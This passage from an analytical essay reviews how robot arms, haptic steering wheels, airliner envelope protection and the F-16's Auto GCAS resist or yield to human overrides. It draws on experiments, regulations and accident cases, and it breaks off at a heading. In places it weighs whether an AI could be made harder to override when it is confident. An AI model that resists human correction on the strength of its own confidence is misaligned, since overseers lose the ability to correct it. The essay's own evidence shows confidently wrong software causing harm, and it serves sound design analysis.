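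Twelve people used the arm to move and stack small objects. They succeeded in 83% of trials when steering without help, 44% when the arm's help was based only on confidence about intent, and 92% when it was based on both kinds of confidence. The gap between the two assisted versions was wider on objects unlike those in the models' training, where the rates were 71%, 25% and 83%. Everyone steered without help first, so practice may explain some of the improvement from 83% to 92%. It can't explain the gap between the assisted versions, because their order varied.

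The skill measure is based on whether the model's planned movements are consistent, but four nearly identical movements could all miss the object. For the intent measure, the researchers smoothed the estimates over time, which cut the rate of wrong switches between tasks from 3.8% to 1.1%. But the smoothing also made the software overconfident, raising the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 8 percentage points to 17, and it can delay the response when a user changes their mind.

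### Giving way when the person disagrees

A simpler approach is to base the robot's share on whether the person agrees with it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compare the direction of the operator's command with the direction of the robot's. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the robot's share is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}.$$

The robot's share of control is 99.8% when the two directions match, 50% when they are at right angles and 0.2% when they are opposite. The robot therefore barely resists the strongest disagreement but resists small corrections much more. An operator who steers 45 degrees away from the robot's course gets only about 1.4% of the control and may have to exaggerate to have any effect.

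The researchers tried this on ten simulated tasks whose objects, layouts or instructions differed from those in the robot's training. The robot succeeded in 15% of attempts by itself and in 97% with the operator's corrections. Fully manual control succeeded in 99% but took 46 seconds on average, compared with 13 under the agreement rule.

The same experiment included a takeover rule, which offered no resistance and gave the operator full control of the arm's movement whenever they touched the controls. It succeeded 93% of the time, also took about 13 seconds, and needed human input in 12% of time steps, compared with 30% for the agreement rule. One person operated the robot throughout these tests, using a gamepad for the agreement rule and a keyboard for the takeover rule, so the small differences are weak evidence about which is better. But the takeover rule's success shows that a robot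 can save its operator a lot of work without resisting corrections.

In *LOPAL* (2026), a robot arm learns a task while a person physically guides it. The arm gives up control quickly when the person applies force and takes it back slowly when they let go.

Zhou and colleagues call the agreement between the two commands a measure of confidence, but it does not estimate how likely the robot is to be right. They acknowledge that blending can fail when the robot is confidently wrong, and they rely on the operator to notice and take over.

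### From wishes to facts

An assistive arm can treat the user's resistance as near-conclusive evidence of what the user wants, but that resistance doesn't settle questions of fact. If the arm's camera shows a glass of water in the way, the user might have good reason to push on, perhaps because the "glass" is a reflection, but might also have failed to see it. It is easier to justify the arm continuing to resist after the user objects in this case than when the software is only guessing at the user's goal.

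An objection is still some evidence about the facts, so the relevant figure is again $q$, the chance that the machine is right once someone has objected. The arms update their estimates continually as the user pushes, but if a prescribing program calculates its confidence only once, before the doctor responds, that figure doesn't take the doctor's objection into account.

Factual systems can also have the problem of the incomplete list. A program that divides its probability among ten diagnoses can be almost certain of one of them when the patient has an eleventh. Making it harder for the doctor to override the program would then repeat the failure with the two decoys. A remedy like that of Zurek and colleagues would check whether any of the ten diagnoses explains the symptoms well and, if none does, stop making the override harder.

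The results on skill also apply to driving systems. As in Inagaki's tanker example, a system can be right about a hazard and still respond badly, so it would need to be confident in its whole plan before resisting the driver.

However, these experiments don't show whether friction prevents mistaken overrides. The researchers told participants which object to grasp or which task to do, so nobody was wrong about the goal. Strong assistance helped when the robot was right because it made up for clumsy or tiring controls. When people fought the robot over where to go, they were right to, so the studies measure the harm from resisting warranted overrides. The lane-change experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe come closer to testing whether friction prevents mistaken ones, because the software was right and some drivers were wrong.

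## The steering wheel that pushes back

In haptic shared control, a driver and a motor share a steering wheel. Unlike the user of a blended robot arm, the driver can feel the machine's push and immediately give way or push harder.

### Stiffness as override friction

In the simplest version, software calculates a target angle for the wheel and a motor pulls the wheel towards it, as a spring would:

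$$\tau = k\,(\theta_m - \theta).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the software's target angle, $\theta$ is the actual angle, $\tau$ is the motor's torque and $k$ is the stiffness. To hold the wheel at another angle, a driver has to apply an equal and opposite torque, so $k$ sets the override friction. Researchers call $k$ the level of haptic authority. When $k$ is zero the driver steers alone, and as $k$ approaches infinity the wheel becomes impossible to move off the target.

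Zwaan (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, used stiffnesses from 0.0085 to 0.0255 newton-metres per degree in a simulator at Delft. Suppose the road is straight, the target is 0 degrees and the driver turns the wheel 20 degrees to get round a parked van. Holding it there takes 0.17 newton-metres at the lowest stiffness and 0.51 at the highest. With all assistance off, the simulated car's wheel already took 0.17, so the spring adds no friction at the lowest setting and 0.34 newton-metres at the highest. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is a push of less than 2 newtons at the rim, about the weight of a phone. (Zwaan's controller also had other terms, which added torque as the car left its planned path.)

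A spring like this resists the driver only when the driver and the software disagree on the angle, and the torque grows with the size of the disagreement. A separate setting determines how much of the steering the motor does when they agree. Against the stiffest setting, a 2-degree correction takes about 0.05 newton-metres and a 40-degree swerve takes about 1. The robot controller of Zhou and colleagues did the reverse, giving way most when the operator disagreed most. Which is better for a car depends on why drivers usually make large swerves. Strong resistance is harmful if they are mostly avoiding something the software has missed, but useful if they are mostly panicking.

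The driver's arms also behave like a spring, and drivers can stiffen them by tensing opposing muscles. If a driver pulls towards an angle $\theta_h$ with stiffness $k_h$, then, ignoring other forces, the wheel settles at

$$\theta = \frac{k\,\theta_m + k_h\,\theta_h}{k + k_h}.$$

This is the same weighted average as in policy blending, with $k/(k+k_h)$ as the machine's share, except that here the driver can change the shares. Suppose the software's target is 0 degrees, the driver's is 20, and both pull with a stiffness of 0.0085 newton-metres per degree. The wheel settles at 10 degrees. If the motor's stiffness triples, the wheel moves to 5. If the driver's stiffness also triples, the wheel returns to 10, but each side is pulling with 0.26 newton-metres instead of 0.09. In Zwaan's computer simulations, too, a driver who stiffened up could cancel the motor's effect on the car's path, but driver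 and motor then pulled harder against each other.

### An obstacle the software didn't know about

*Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, an early paper on such wheels by Griffiths and Gillespie, compares driver and software to two people doing a manual task together. One of them may hold on with a stiffness that "expresses his confidence", and the other can feel it and decide whether to yield. Between two people, then, stiffness makes one partner harder to overrule but also shows how sure that partner is, which may be worth knowing even if the other goes on to overrule them.

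Griffiths and Gillespie's motor had one fixed stiffness rather than one that rose with the software's confidence. They kept it low enough that the extra effort of steering against it was small and unobjectionable. Eleven people used the wheel to steer a simulated car along a winding road at 7 metres per second, staying as close to the centre line as they could. The software had an exact map of the road but no information about the cylinders standing on the centre line, so without a driver the car would have hit every one.

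In one test, the screen stayed blank unless the driver pressed a key for a one-second glimpse of the road. With the motor on, drivers strayed about a third less from the line between obstacles and asked for 29% fewer glimpses. In another, they had to identify which of three loudspeakers had just sounded, and they responded 18 milliseconds faster with the motor on. The price was more collisions:

| Test | Obstacles hit, motor off | Obstacles hit, motor on |
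|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Steering with glimpses of the road | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Steering while locating sounds | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The increase in the last row could easily be chance, but the other two were statistically significant.

Drivers were right to override the motor whenever they swerved around a cylinder, but the spring resisted every swerve. The spring was weak, so the extra collisions probably didn't happen because drivers lacked the strength to turn. Drivers may have pushed as hard as usual and turned less than they intended, as the formula for two springs predicts. They may also have relied on the motor and paid less attention. They looked at the road less often with the motor on, even though only looking could reveal a cylinder, which gives some support to the second explanation. The experiment can't separate the two. In either case, the harm occurred with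 a force that the designers had chosen to be unobtrusive, so keeping the force low is not enough to protect people from software that steers towards a hazard.

Scaling stiffness with confidence would probably have made things worse. Software with a perfect map but no way to represent a cylinder would have been almost certain of its target angle everywhere, so the wheel would have been at its stiffest beside every obstacle. The robot arm with only decoys on its list has the same problem. Griffiths and Gillespie suggest adding a collision warning, releasing the wheel when a collision is imminent, or having the software help with the evasive manoeuvre. All three help only with hazards that the car's sensors and software can recognise.

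### Stiffness that rises with danger

Zwaan's wheel did change its stiffness, but according to danger. The software estimated the time to lane crossing, meaning how many seconds the car would take to leave its lane if it kept roughly to its present course. Above two seconds, the wheel had the lowest stiffness, $k_{\min}$. Below that, it stiffened along part of a cosine curve:

$$k = k_{\min} + k_{\text{add}}\left[1 + \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,(t+2)}{4}\right)\right],$$

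where $t$ is the time to lane crossing in seconds and $k_{\text{add}}$ is the greatest added stiffness, 0.017 newton-metres per degree. One second from the edge of the lane, the stiffness was about 0.0135, and at the edge it was 0.0255. It rose no further after that, because Zwaan wanted drivers always to be able to overrule the system, which might not understand their reasons for leaving the lane. The two-second threshold came from earlier research in which drivers on straight roads corrected their course at about 1.3 seconds on average. Most people would therefore feel little resistance while driving as they normally do.

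Zwaan chose a smooth curve because of problems with earlier designs. In one study, the wheel gave guidance only when the car left a band around the middle of the lane. Drivers found the switching hard to predict, and the car tended to weave around the threshold. This is a practical argument for gradual friction, because a driver has to steer through the transition that the simple expected-loss rule creates between no friction below a threshold and a block above it. In another design, stiffness grew with the car's distance from the software's planned path. This made performance worse by increasing the conflict whenever the driver preferred a different path.

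Fourteen current and former Delft students drove the simulator at 24 metres per second on a road whose lanes alternated between 3.6 and 2.2 metres wide. Each drove without assistance, with a fixed soft wheel, with a fixed stiff wheel and with two adaptive wheels. One adaptive wheel stiffened in both directions near the edge of the lane. The other was designed to resist steering towards the edge but not steering back to safety.

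On straight roads and wide curves, drivers applied less torque against the adaptive wheels than against the fixed stiff one. In wide curves, they spent 30% of the time steering against the stiff wheel, compared with 11% for the others. On narrow roads, they made fewer back-and-forth corrections with the adaptive wheels than with the soft one. All four assisted wheels gave larger safety margins than unassisted driving, but the margins and drivers' ratings of workload and satisfaction hardly differed among the four. The directional wheel performed no differently from the other adaptive wheel, but this was a weak test because their average stiffness differed by only about 10% on narrow roads and less on wide ones.

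In wide curves, the software's planned path cut the curve more sharply than the drivers did, which left less room at the edge of the lane. The conflicts there weren't caused by careless driving, since the stiff wheel was resisting people who, on average, kept a larger safety margin than the software would have.

### Danger and confidence are different things

A car can be in danger while its software is unsure, and safe while its software is certain. A wheel that stiffened with danger would often behave differently from one that stiffened with confidence:

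| Situation | Stiffness scaled with danger | Stiffness scaled with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-lane, clear markings | Soft | Stiff |
| Drifting towards the edge, clear markings | Stiff | Stiff |
| Apparently mid-lane, markings under snow | Soft | Soft |
| Apparently drifting, markings under snow | Stiff | Soft |

The first row describes most motorway driving. A confidence-scaled wheel would be stiff there, although a driver who moved 30 cm to the left would do no harm. The closest match in Zwaan's experiment was the fixed stiff wheel, which was as stiff in the middle of a wide lane as at its edge. Drivers struggled with it more and were not clearly safer than with the soft wheel. In the last row, the danger-scaled wheel will resist at full strength even though its software may have misjudged where the lane is.

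In the expected-loss rule, confidence affects the chance that the machine is right once the driver objects, while danger affects how much is lost if either of them is wrong. Danger can raise both losses. If a lorry is coming the other way, letting the driver drift over the line could kill someone, but so could resisting a driver who has to swerve to avoid it. If both losses grow tenfold, friction still reduces expected loss from the same level of confidence as before, but a mistake in setting that level adds ten times as much expected loss.

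Stiffening the wheel near the edge of the lane therefore makes sense only if the software is usually right when drivers resist it there. On Zwaan's road, it almost always would have been right, because there were no junctions or other traffic and drivers had instructions to stay in their lane. On a real road, some drivers would have a good reason to cross the line, such as avoiding a cyclist or a pothole.

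### Stiffness that falls when the driver grips harder

Izadi (2022), in *Towards Explainable Robots*, tested a steering wheel whose stiffness depended on how much confidence the software placed in the driver, which it inferred from the driver's grip. If the driver held on tightly, the software gave more weight to the driver's intended path and resisted less, while a loose grip made it favor its own path and resist more.

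The test used an obstacle that the car could pass on either side. This makes sharing a wheel hard, because the average of two good plans can be a bad one. If the software steers 15 degrees left and the driver steers 15 degrees right with equal stiffness, the wheel settles at 0 degrees and the car goes straight into the obstacle.

Twenty-seven people drove past ten obstacles per run at 13 metres per second, with about three seconds to react to each. An arrow told them which side to take, and for six of the ten obstacles it pointed to the opposite side from the software's path. A second message told them to hold the wheel tightly or loosely. Izadi compared the grip-sensitive wheel with one that always favoured the driver's path and one that always favoured its own. One measure was how much room drivers left beyond a safety margin around the obstacle:

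| Wheel | Room when both chose the same side | Room when they chose opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the driver's path | 1.5 m | 1.1 m |
| Favours its own path | 1.5 m | 0.4 m |
| Depends on the driver's grip | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

When the driver disagreed with the wheel that favoured its own path, the car passed much closer to the obstacle, although both sides were safe. Drivers hit 12 of 540 obstacles with the wheel that favoured them and 15 with the wheel that favoured its own path. For the grip-sensitive wheel, Izadi gives a total of 4, but the counts for the separate conditions add up to 6. Izadi reports the grip-sensitive wheel's advantage as statistically significant, but if each obstacle counts as an independent trial, a gap as large as that between 6 and 12 would arise by chance about one time in five. Disagreement doesn't seem to have caused most of the collisions. With the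 wheel that favoured the driver, people hit 3.2% of obstacles when they agreed with the software and 1.5% when they disagreed.

The grip-sensitive wheel did worst when drivers wanted to take a different path but held on loosely, which is when it was designed to keep to its own path. They hit 5 of 162 obstacles in that condition, compared with 1 of 162 when they wanted a different path and held on tightly. The numbers are small, but they suggest it is risky to treat a light grip as a lack of conviction. These drivers knew which way they wanted to go and were holding the wheel loosely because they were following instructions in a message.

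Grip could also be a misleading signal in a real car. Izadi measured each person's grip range first, so that weak hands wouldn't register as doubt. But a driver who has panicked may grip as hard as one who has seen a child run into the road, and the wheel would give way to both.

Stiffness was fixed in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, rose with danger in Zwaan's and fell with the driver's grip in Izadi's. None of the three varied it with the software's confidence in its own path. They also provide little evidence on whether stiffness prevents mistaken overrides. The cylinders justified every override in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, Zwaan's drivers had no reason to leave their lane, and both paths in Izadi's test were safe. The lane-change experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe remain the more direct evidence.

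A designer could avoid the left-or-right problem by letting only one party steer at a time, which engineers call traded control. Izadi objects that handovers take time, that drivers may be mistaken about who is in charge, and that a driver who has not been steering may not know what is happening on the road. Zwaan likewise prefers shared control because it keeps the driver involved. But steering doesn't guarantee attention. The drivers in the Griffiths and Gillespie experiment steered throughout and still looked at the road less when the motor helped.

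### The legal limit on steering force

Vehicle regulations limit how hard a steering system may resist the driver. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN commission that drafts vehicle rules for many countries (UNECE), covers systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires that the driver be able to override the system's steering by turning the wheel, using no more than 50 newtons of force. On a 38 cm wheel, that limit equals 9.5 newton-metres of torque, nearly 19 times what is needed to hold Zwaan's stiffest spring at 20 degrees.

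The older steering rule, UN Regulation No 79, has the same limit. The version reproduced in a draft standard from the Australian Department of Infrastructure applies it to lane keeping, to brief corrective steering and to emergency steering, which may begin only when the car detects a risk of collision. A manufacturer seeking approval for emergency steering must also explain how the design keeps the force needed to override it below 50 newtons. The limit is therefore the same for emergency steering as for lane keeping. It also appears to rule out what Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection for these systems, since no amount of force would override a car that ignored the driver's steering.

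An early draft of the rule for automatic steering simply required manufacturers to suppress "excessive intervention". In its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), OICA, the international association of carmakers, asked for objective thresholds instead. After a later bench test of the 50-newton figure, OICA reported that all the participants found the force easy to handle and suitable for every type of steering function under discussion. A bench test can show that people are strong enough to override a wheel, but not that a startled driver will push hard enough in time.

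None of these override limits depends on the software's confidence. Their wording would allow a manufacturer to build a wheel that took 10 newtons to override when confidence was low and 50 when it was high, provided that the driver's steering still took priority, but no level of confidence would permit more than 50. Elsewhere, Regulation No 171 uses something close to confidence to reduce the machine's role. If a system detects that it is outside the conditions it was designed for, or that it has a fault that affects safety, such as a blocked sensor, it must stop assisting in a controlled way and notify the driver.

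The regulation also treats stopping the system differently from substituting the driver's own action for the system's. A driver must be able to switch the system off at any time. If the driver brakes harder than the system, it stops controlling speed until the driver takes a separate action to resume it. But the system may stay active after a steering override, letting the driver make a small correction, such as steering around a pothole.

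UNECE relies on monitoring rather than a stiffer wheel to deal with drivers' own errors. It warns in the regulation's introduction that the better a system becomes, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. Above 10 km/h, the car must therefore prompt drivers to put their hands back on the wheel after they have been off it for five seconds, or ten if the car can confirm they are watching the road. If drivers ignore repeated warnings, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

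## Aircraft that limit what a pilot can command

The rules for cars let a motor resist the driver's commands but not block them, while some airliners do block a pilot's commands beyond a certain limit. If the pilot of an Airbus A330 pulls the stick all the way back to clear a mountain, the aircraft pitches up as sharply as its software allows, and pulling harder has no further effect. The pilot of a Boeing 777 feels growing resistance near the same kind of limit but can overcome it by pushing or pulling harder.

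Both aircraft are fly-by-wire. In older airliners, cables run from the cockpit to the hydraulic valves that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the controls, and computers turn those measurements into electrical commands. Software on these computers can alter the pilot's commands, and envelope protection does this to keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank, load and angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

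### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus uses hard limits, which no pilot input can exceed while the protections are working. These are the main ones, mostly as given in SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an aviation-safety reference based here on the A330:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 30° nose up, 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67° with the stick held fully over |
| Load | 2.5 g with the flaps up |
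| Angle of attack | A fixed maximum, even with the stick fully back |

At 2.5 g, the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight. A level turn at bank angle $\phi$ takes a load of $1/\cos\phi$, which is 2.56 g at 67°, so the bank and load limits nearly coincide. A milder limit applies at 33° of bank. If the pilot lets go of the stick beyond that angle, the aircraft rolls back to 33°, so the pilot must keep holding the stick to stay in a steeper turn.

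Boeing lets pilots exceed its limits. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, explains that when a pilot rolls the 777 past a set bank angle, a motor pushes back on the control wheel, but the pilot can continue by pushing harder. To stall the aircraft, the pilot must likewise pull hard, despite several warnings. The 777 also has a guarded switch on the overhead panel that disconnects the main flight computers and removes the protections.

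In both designs, resistance depends on how close the aircraft is to a limit, much as Zwaan's steering wheel stiffened near the edge of the lane. Neither design estimates the chance that the pilot has a good reason to go further.

### Why the makers chose differently

Airbus says its protections are meant to give pilots the aircraft's best performance while reducing the risk that they lose control of it or damage it. A pilot who can't overshoot a limit can go straight to it without having to be careful.

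Airbus also needed some form of protection for certification. A conventional aircraft that slows below its set speed tends to lower its nose and speed up again. As Niedermeier and Lambregts explain in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, Airbus's software instead tends to hold the flight path when the pilot lets go, even if the aircraft is losing speed. This behaviour did not meet the American rule on speed stability, so Airbus had to show equivalent safety by adding protections at the limits of the flight envelope. Boeing's software keeps the conventional behaviour by correcting departures from a chosen speed.

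The cockpit controls may also have mattered, since the 777 has a large control column and wheel, while an Airbus has a small sidestick. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) cites unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight-research company, suggesting that gradually rising force works badly on controls that move only a short way. Rogers writes that Airbus may therefore have had no choice but to use hard limits. Making an AI gradually harder to override likewise requires a control that lets the person feel how the resistance changes.

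Boeing wanted the 777 to feel familiar to pilots trained on its earlier aircraft and to let them leave the normal flight envelope if they judged it necessary. Rogers, an airline captain who chaired a committee of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, supports the second aim. A designer who prevents pilots from exceeding a limit has to have foreseen every situation in which they might need to, or the design replaces pilot error with designer error.

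His best example is the F-16 fighter, which also had hard limits. Its designers did not predict that it could enter a deep stall, a stable stall from which the normal controls could not recover it. The flight computers blocked the control movements the pilot needed to escape, leaving ejection as the only option. The manufacturer later added a manual override. The computers had read their sensors correctly but enforced rules that were wrong for a situation nobody had put into the model, as happened with the robot arm whose list of targets held only decoys.

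The safety record favours envelope protection in general. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths, none of them in a fly-by-wire aircraft. Two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled and crashed soon after that period, both after faulty sensors had impaired their protections. Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. But newer airliners differ from older ones in many other ways, and Airbus includes the 777 and 787 among aircraft with such protection. Neither figure can show whether hard limits are safer than soft ones.

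### The 1999 flight tests

Rogers's committee compared the two designs in flight, using an A330-200 at Toulouse and a 777-300 at Seattle. The pilots simulated an escape from controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Ground-proximity systems usually give 5 to 60 seconds' warning, so the height an aircraft loses before it starts to climb can determine whether it hits the ground.

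The standard technique came from conventional aircraft. The pilot applies full thrust, raises the nose at about 3 degrees per second to between 15 and 20 degrees, and holds it there unless the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column, warns of a stall. Pulling up slowly guards against stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Airbus recommended a simpler technique, in which the pilot applies full thrust and pulls the stick all the way back at once, and the software keeps the aircraft within its limits.

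In the A330, the full pull gave better and more consistent results than the gentler one, with no greater risk of exceeding a limit, and pilots needed no special training to do it. But none of the American airlines that flew these aircraft had adopted Airbus's procedure, because none considered it prudent. Their pilots were as careful as they would have been without the protection, so they lost part of its benefit.

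In the 777, too, an aggressive pull to 17.5 degrees generally worked better than the standard technique. Although the aircraft's limits were soft, the pilots could pull abruptly without fear of stalling or overstressing it. Rogers reports no distinct advantage for either design when pilots simply made a set control movement, but when they had to adjust the controls to reach a target, they got there faster and more consistently in the A330. The 777's soft limits allowed higher pitch rates and loads, so it spent less time below the height at which the manoeuvre began, but it did not necessarily lose less height.

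The evaluation team still preferred soft limits. Rogers calls this "a subjective judgement", based on the possibility of situations the designers had not foreseen. A pilots' union has a reason to favour pilot authority, so the findings in favour of the A330 are more credible than the preference for soft limits. The tests could not settle which kind of limit is better. The sensors and computers were working and the designers had planned for the manoeuvre, which are the conditions in which a hard limit should do best. The aircraft also differed in much more than their limits.

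A hard limit might have helped in 1995, when an American Airlines jet with conventional controls hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew had tried to climb away. Investigators calculated that if the pilots had held the best angle of attack perfectly, the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point where it struck. That is difficult to do by hand, following the stick shaker, but in an A330, which has a hard limit, the pilot would only have had to hold the stick back.

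### When the pilot needs more than the limit

Hard limits can do harm when an aircraft could avoid the ground only by exceeding them. Suppose it is diving at an angle $\gamma$ and a constant speed $v$, and the pilot pulls out at a load of $n$ times gravity. Ignoring the time it takes to build up the load, the height lost is

$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right).$$

An aircraft pulling out of a 20-degree dive at 300 knots loses about 310 feet at 2.5 g and 170 feet at 3.75 g. The 3.75 g figure comes from American rules, which require a 50% margin between the design limit and structural failure, so an airframe designed for 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g. Rogers calculates by simple scaling that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand 4.9 g, but acknowledges that no engineering analysis supported that number.

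At least one crew has exceeded 2.5 g while recovering an aircraft. Rogers cites a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. Limiting pilots to 2.5 g protects the aircraft's structure, but that doesn't help if the aircraft hits the ground because it couldn't pull up harder.

Such cases are rare, whereas a startled pilot may often pull too hard. In terms of the expected-loss rule, the hard limit prevents many mistaken overrides but also blocks a few warranted ones, and either error can be fatal. To avoid part of this trade-off, Rogers proposes keeping Airbus's hard limits, so that a full pull always gives the most performance allowed, and adding a button that releases them. He also suggests calculating the load limit from the aircraft's current weight, speed and balance instead of fixing it in advance.

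A stiff control makes an override harder by requiring more force, but a pilot who pulls as hard as possible may be panicking or may have a good reason. Force alone can't distinguish the two, just as Izadi's steering wheel couldn't distinguish a panicked grip from a determined one. A pilot is less likely to press the separate button by reflex. The button also takes little strength, although the pilot has to remember it in the few seconds available.

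The MD-90, an airliner without fly-by-wire controls of this kind, had a similar arrangement for its engines. Pushing the throttles forward normally gave 25,000 or 28,000 pounds of thrust per engine, depending on the version, but in an emergency, such as a sudden loss of wind speed near the ground, the pilot could push them through a bar to get more than 30,000.

### Fewer limits when the data fail

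Airbus's limits are hard only while the flight computers have what they need to enforce them. Airbus calls the full set of rules normal law. When sensors, computers or other equipment fail, the aircraft drops to alternate law and then to direct law, in which the control surfaces simply follow the stick. SKYbrary gives these steps for the A330:

| Law | Examples of what triggers it | Limits that remain |
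|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing has failed that matters to it | All |
| Alternate 1 | A fault in one air-data unit or one elevator | Load and bank; weaker speed and angle-of-attack protection |
| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air-data units or two inertial units | Load; in some cases, weaker speed and angle-of-attack protection |
| Direct | Failure of all three inertial units or all three primary computers | None |

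(The air-data units supply measurements such as airspeed, and the inertial units measure attitude and movement. Airbus's own account is slightly different, in that normal law's protections survive any single failure.)

The computers detect many faults by comparing sensors that measure the same thing. Bartley describes how this works on the 777, which has three radio altimeters. The computers use the middle reading, so if the altimeters read 200, 205 and 500 feet, they use 205. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two read 200 and 500, the computers cannot tell which is right, so they discard both. If enough such failures accumulate, such as the loss of all air data, the 777 drops to a secondary mode without envelope protection.

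Of the systems in everyday use, these aircraft may come closest to making friction depend on confidence. As the computers' data become less trustworthy, the pilot gets more authority, in steps the designers set in advance. But the aircraft differ in several ways from the proposal to scale friction.

The limits can only loosen from normal law, so perfect agreement among the sensors does not make them tighter than usual. The computers also assess their data and equipment, not the pilot's decision. Some triggers, such as a faulty elevator, reduce what the computers can do without making the facts any less certain. This resembles the skill confidence that Du and colleagues measured in a robot arm. Sensors can also agree and be wrong, because two that fail in the same way can outvote one that works.

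Giving authority back to the crew also removes protection just as something has gone wrong, and the crew has to remember which limits still apply. Niedermeier and Lambregts note that the aircraft tends to handle differently in each backup mode, which demands more skill from pilots than earlier aircraft did. Pilots may therefore be more likely to make a mistaken override when the software is less able to prevent it.

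Since 2020, Airbus has responded by upgrading its fly-by-wire aircraft so that more of the protections remain available in alternate law. One addition estimates airspeed from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load on it if the usual airspeed sensors fail. An independent source of data gives the computers a better basis for confidence, which is preferable to enforcing the same limits using data they can't check.

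### A machine that acts at the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from a fighter pilot for a few seconds. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Often the pilot has passed out under high g or lost track of which way is up. A warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot, so Auto GCAS flies the escape itself. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then hands back control.

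Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list its design priorities in order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid a collision with the ground.

Avoiding the ground is the system's purpose, but it comes last in the order of priorities. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft, explains what this order means in practice. If the software can't verify its sensors' reading of the aircraft's attitude, or can't confirm that a crash is imminent, it does nothing, even though someone could die as a result.

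The second priority determines when the system acts. To find out how long it had to wait, researchers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. This gave a time before impact after which pilots would not consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance. The system has to act in the short interval, called the nuisance budget, between that moment and the last one at which the aircraft could still clear the ground.

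Waiting gives the system much stronger evidence that the pilot needs help, because few alert pilots would leave it until the last moment to pull up. As an invented example, suppose that the pilot is incapacitated in one dive in 10,000, and that half of alert pilots have not begun to pull up ten seconds before impact. At that point, the odds that a pilot who hasn't pulled up is incapacitated are only about 1 to 5,000. If just one alert pilot in a million would wait until the last moment, the odds by then are about 100 to 1.

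Pilots can still overrule the system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions a pilot override, and Lyons and colleagues note that pilots can switch the system off. Two arrows on the pilot's display also move toward each other as an activation approaches, so an alert pilot can pull up first. Auto GCAS thus has very high confidence but can still be overridden, whereas the argument for scaling resistance with confidence implies that overriding it should be harder.

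The results have been good. Air Combat Command reports that in testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent trials, they would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it has also saved three F-22s. The FAA VAIL Project reports that in more than eight years, no F-16 fitted with the system had flown into the ground in the way it was built to prevent. If that is right, no F-16 pilot had overridden the system or switched it off and then crashed that way.

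These saves are weaker evidence about override friction than they may seem, because many involved an unconscious pilot, who could not object. People also readily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, as Inagaki and Sheridan found with drivers. A disoriented pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft is climbing might fight the recovery, but the published totals do not show how often that happened.

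Easy overrides may also have helped keep the system in use, since pilots who found it intrusive could have left it off and lost its protection. When Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, the main reason the pilots gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. But the researchers warn that pilots who trust it too much could fly more aggressively and rely on it to save them.

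In 1999, Rogers objected to a similar system that Airbus was considering for the very large airliner that became the A380. He called it "unconscionable" to build an automatic pull-up that pilots could not override. He knew of ground-proximity warnings that had sounded in aircraft circling at high altitude because the radar altimeter had picked up another aircraft below. A sudden automatic climb there could have caused a disaster. Auto GCAS addresses much of this objection by using a terrain map, acting only at the last moment and letting the pilot override it.

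It is harder for the software to wait before taking control in an airliner than in a fighter. Fighters have enough thrust to climb steeply, so a single manoeuvre started very late is usually enough. The FAA VAIL Project's version for slower aircraft has to choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. An aircraft that climbs poorly also has to start sooner, when an alert crew might still be about to act, so the software would have to take control with less certainty that the crew needed it. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans to put such a system on their airliners in the near future.

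## When the flight computer was sure and wrong

False angle-of-attack readings led flight computers to push the nose down on an Airbus A330 in 2008, an Airbus A321 in 2014, and two Boeing 737 MAXs in 2018 and 2019. The computers' confidence was implicit in their rules for accepting a sensor reading; none of them calculated a probability of being right. Once a false reading satisfied those rules, the software acted on it as it would on a true one.

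### Qantas 72: spikes that got past the filter

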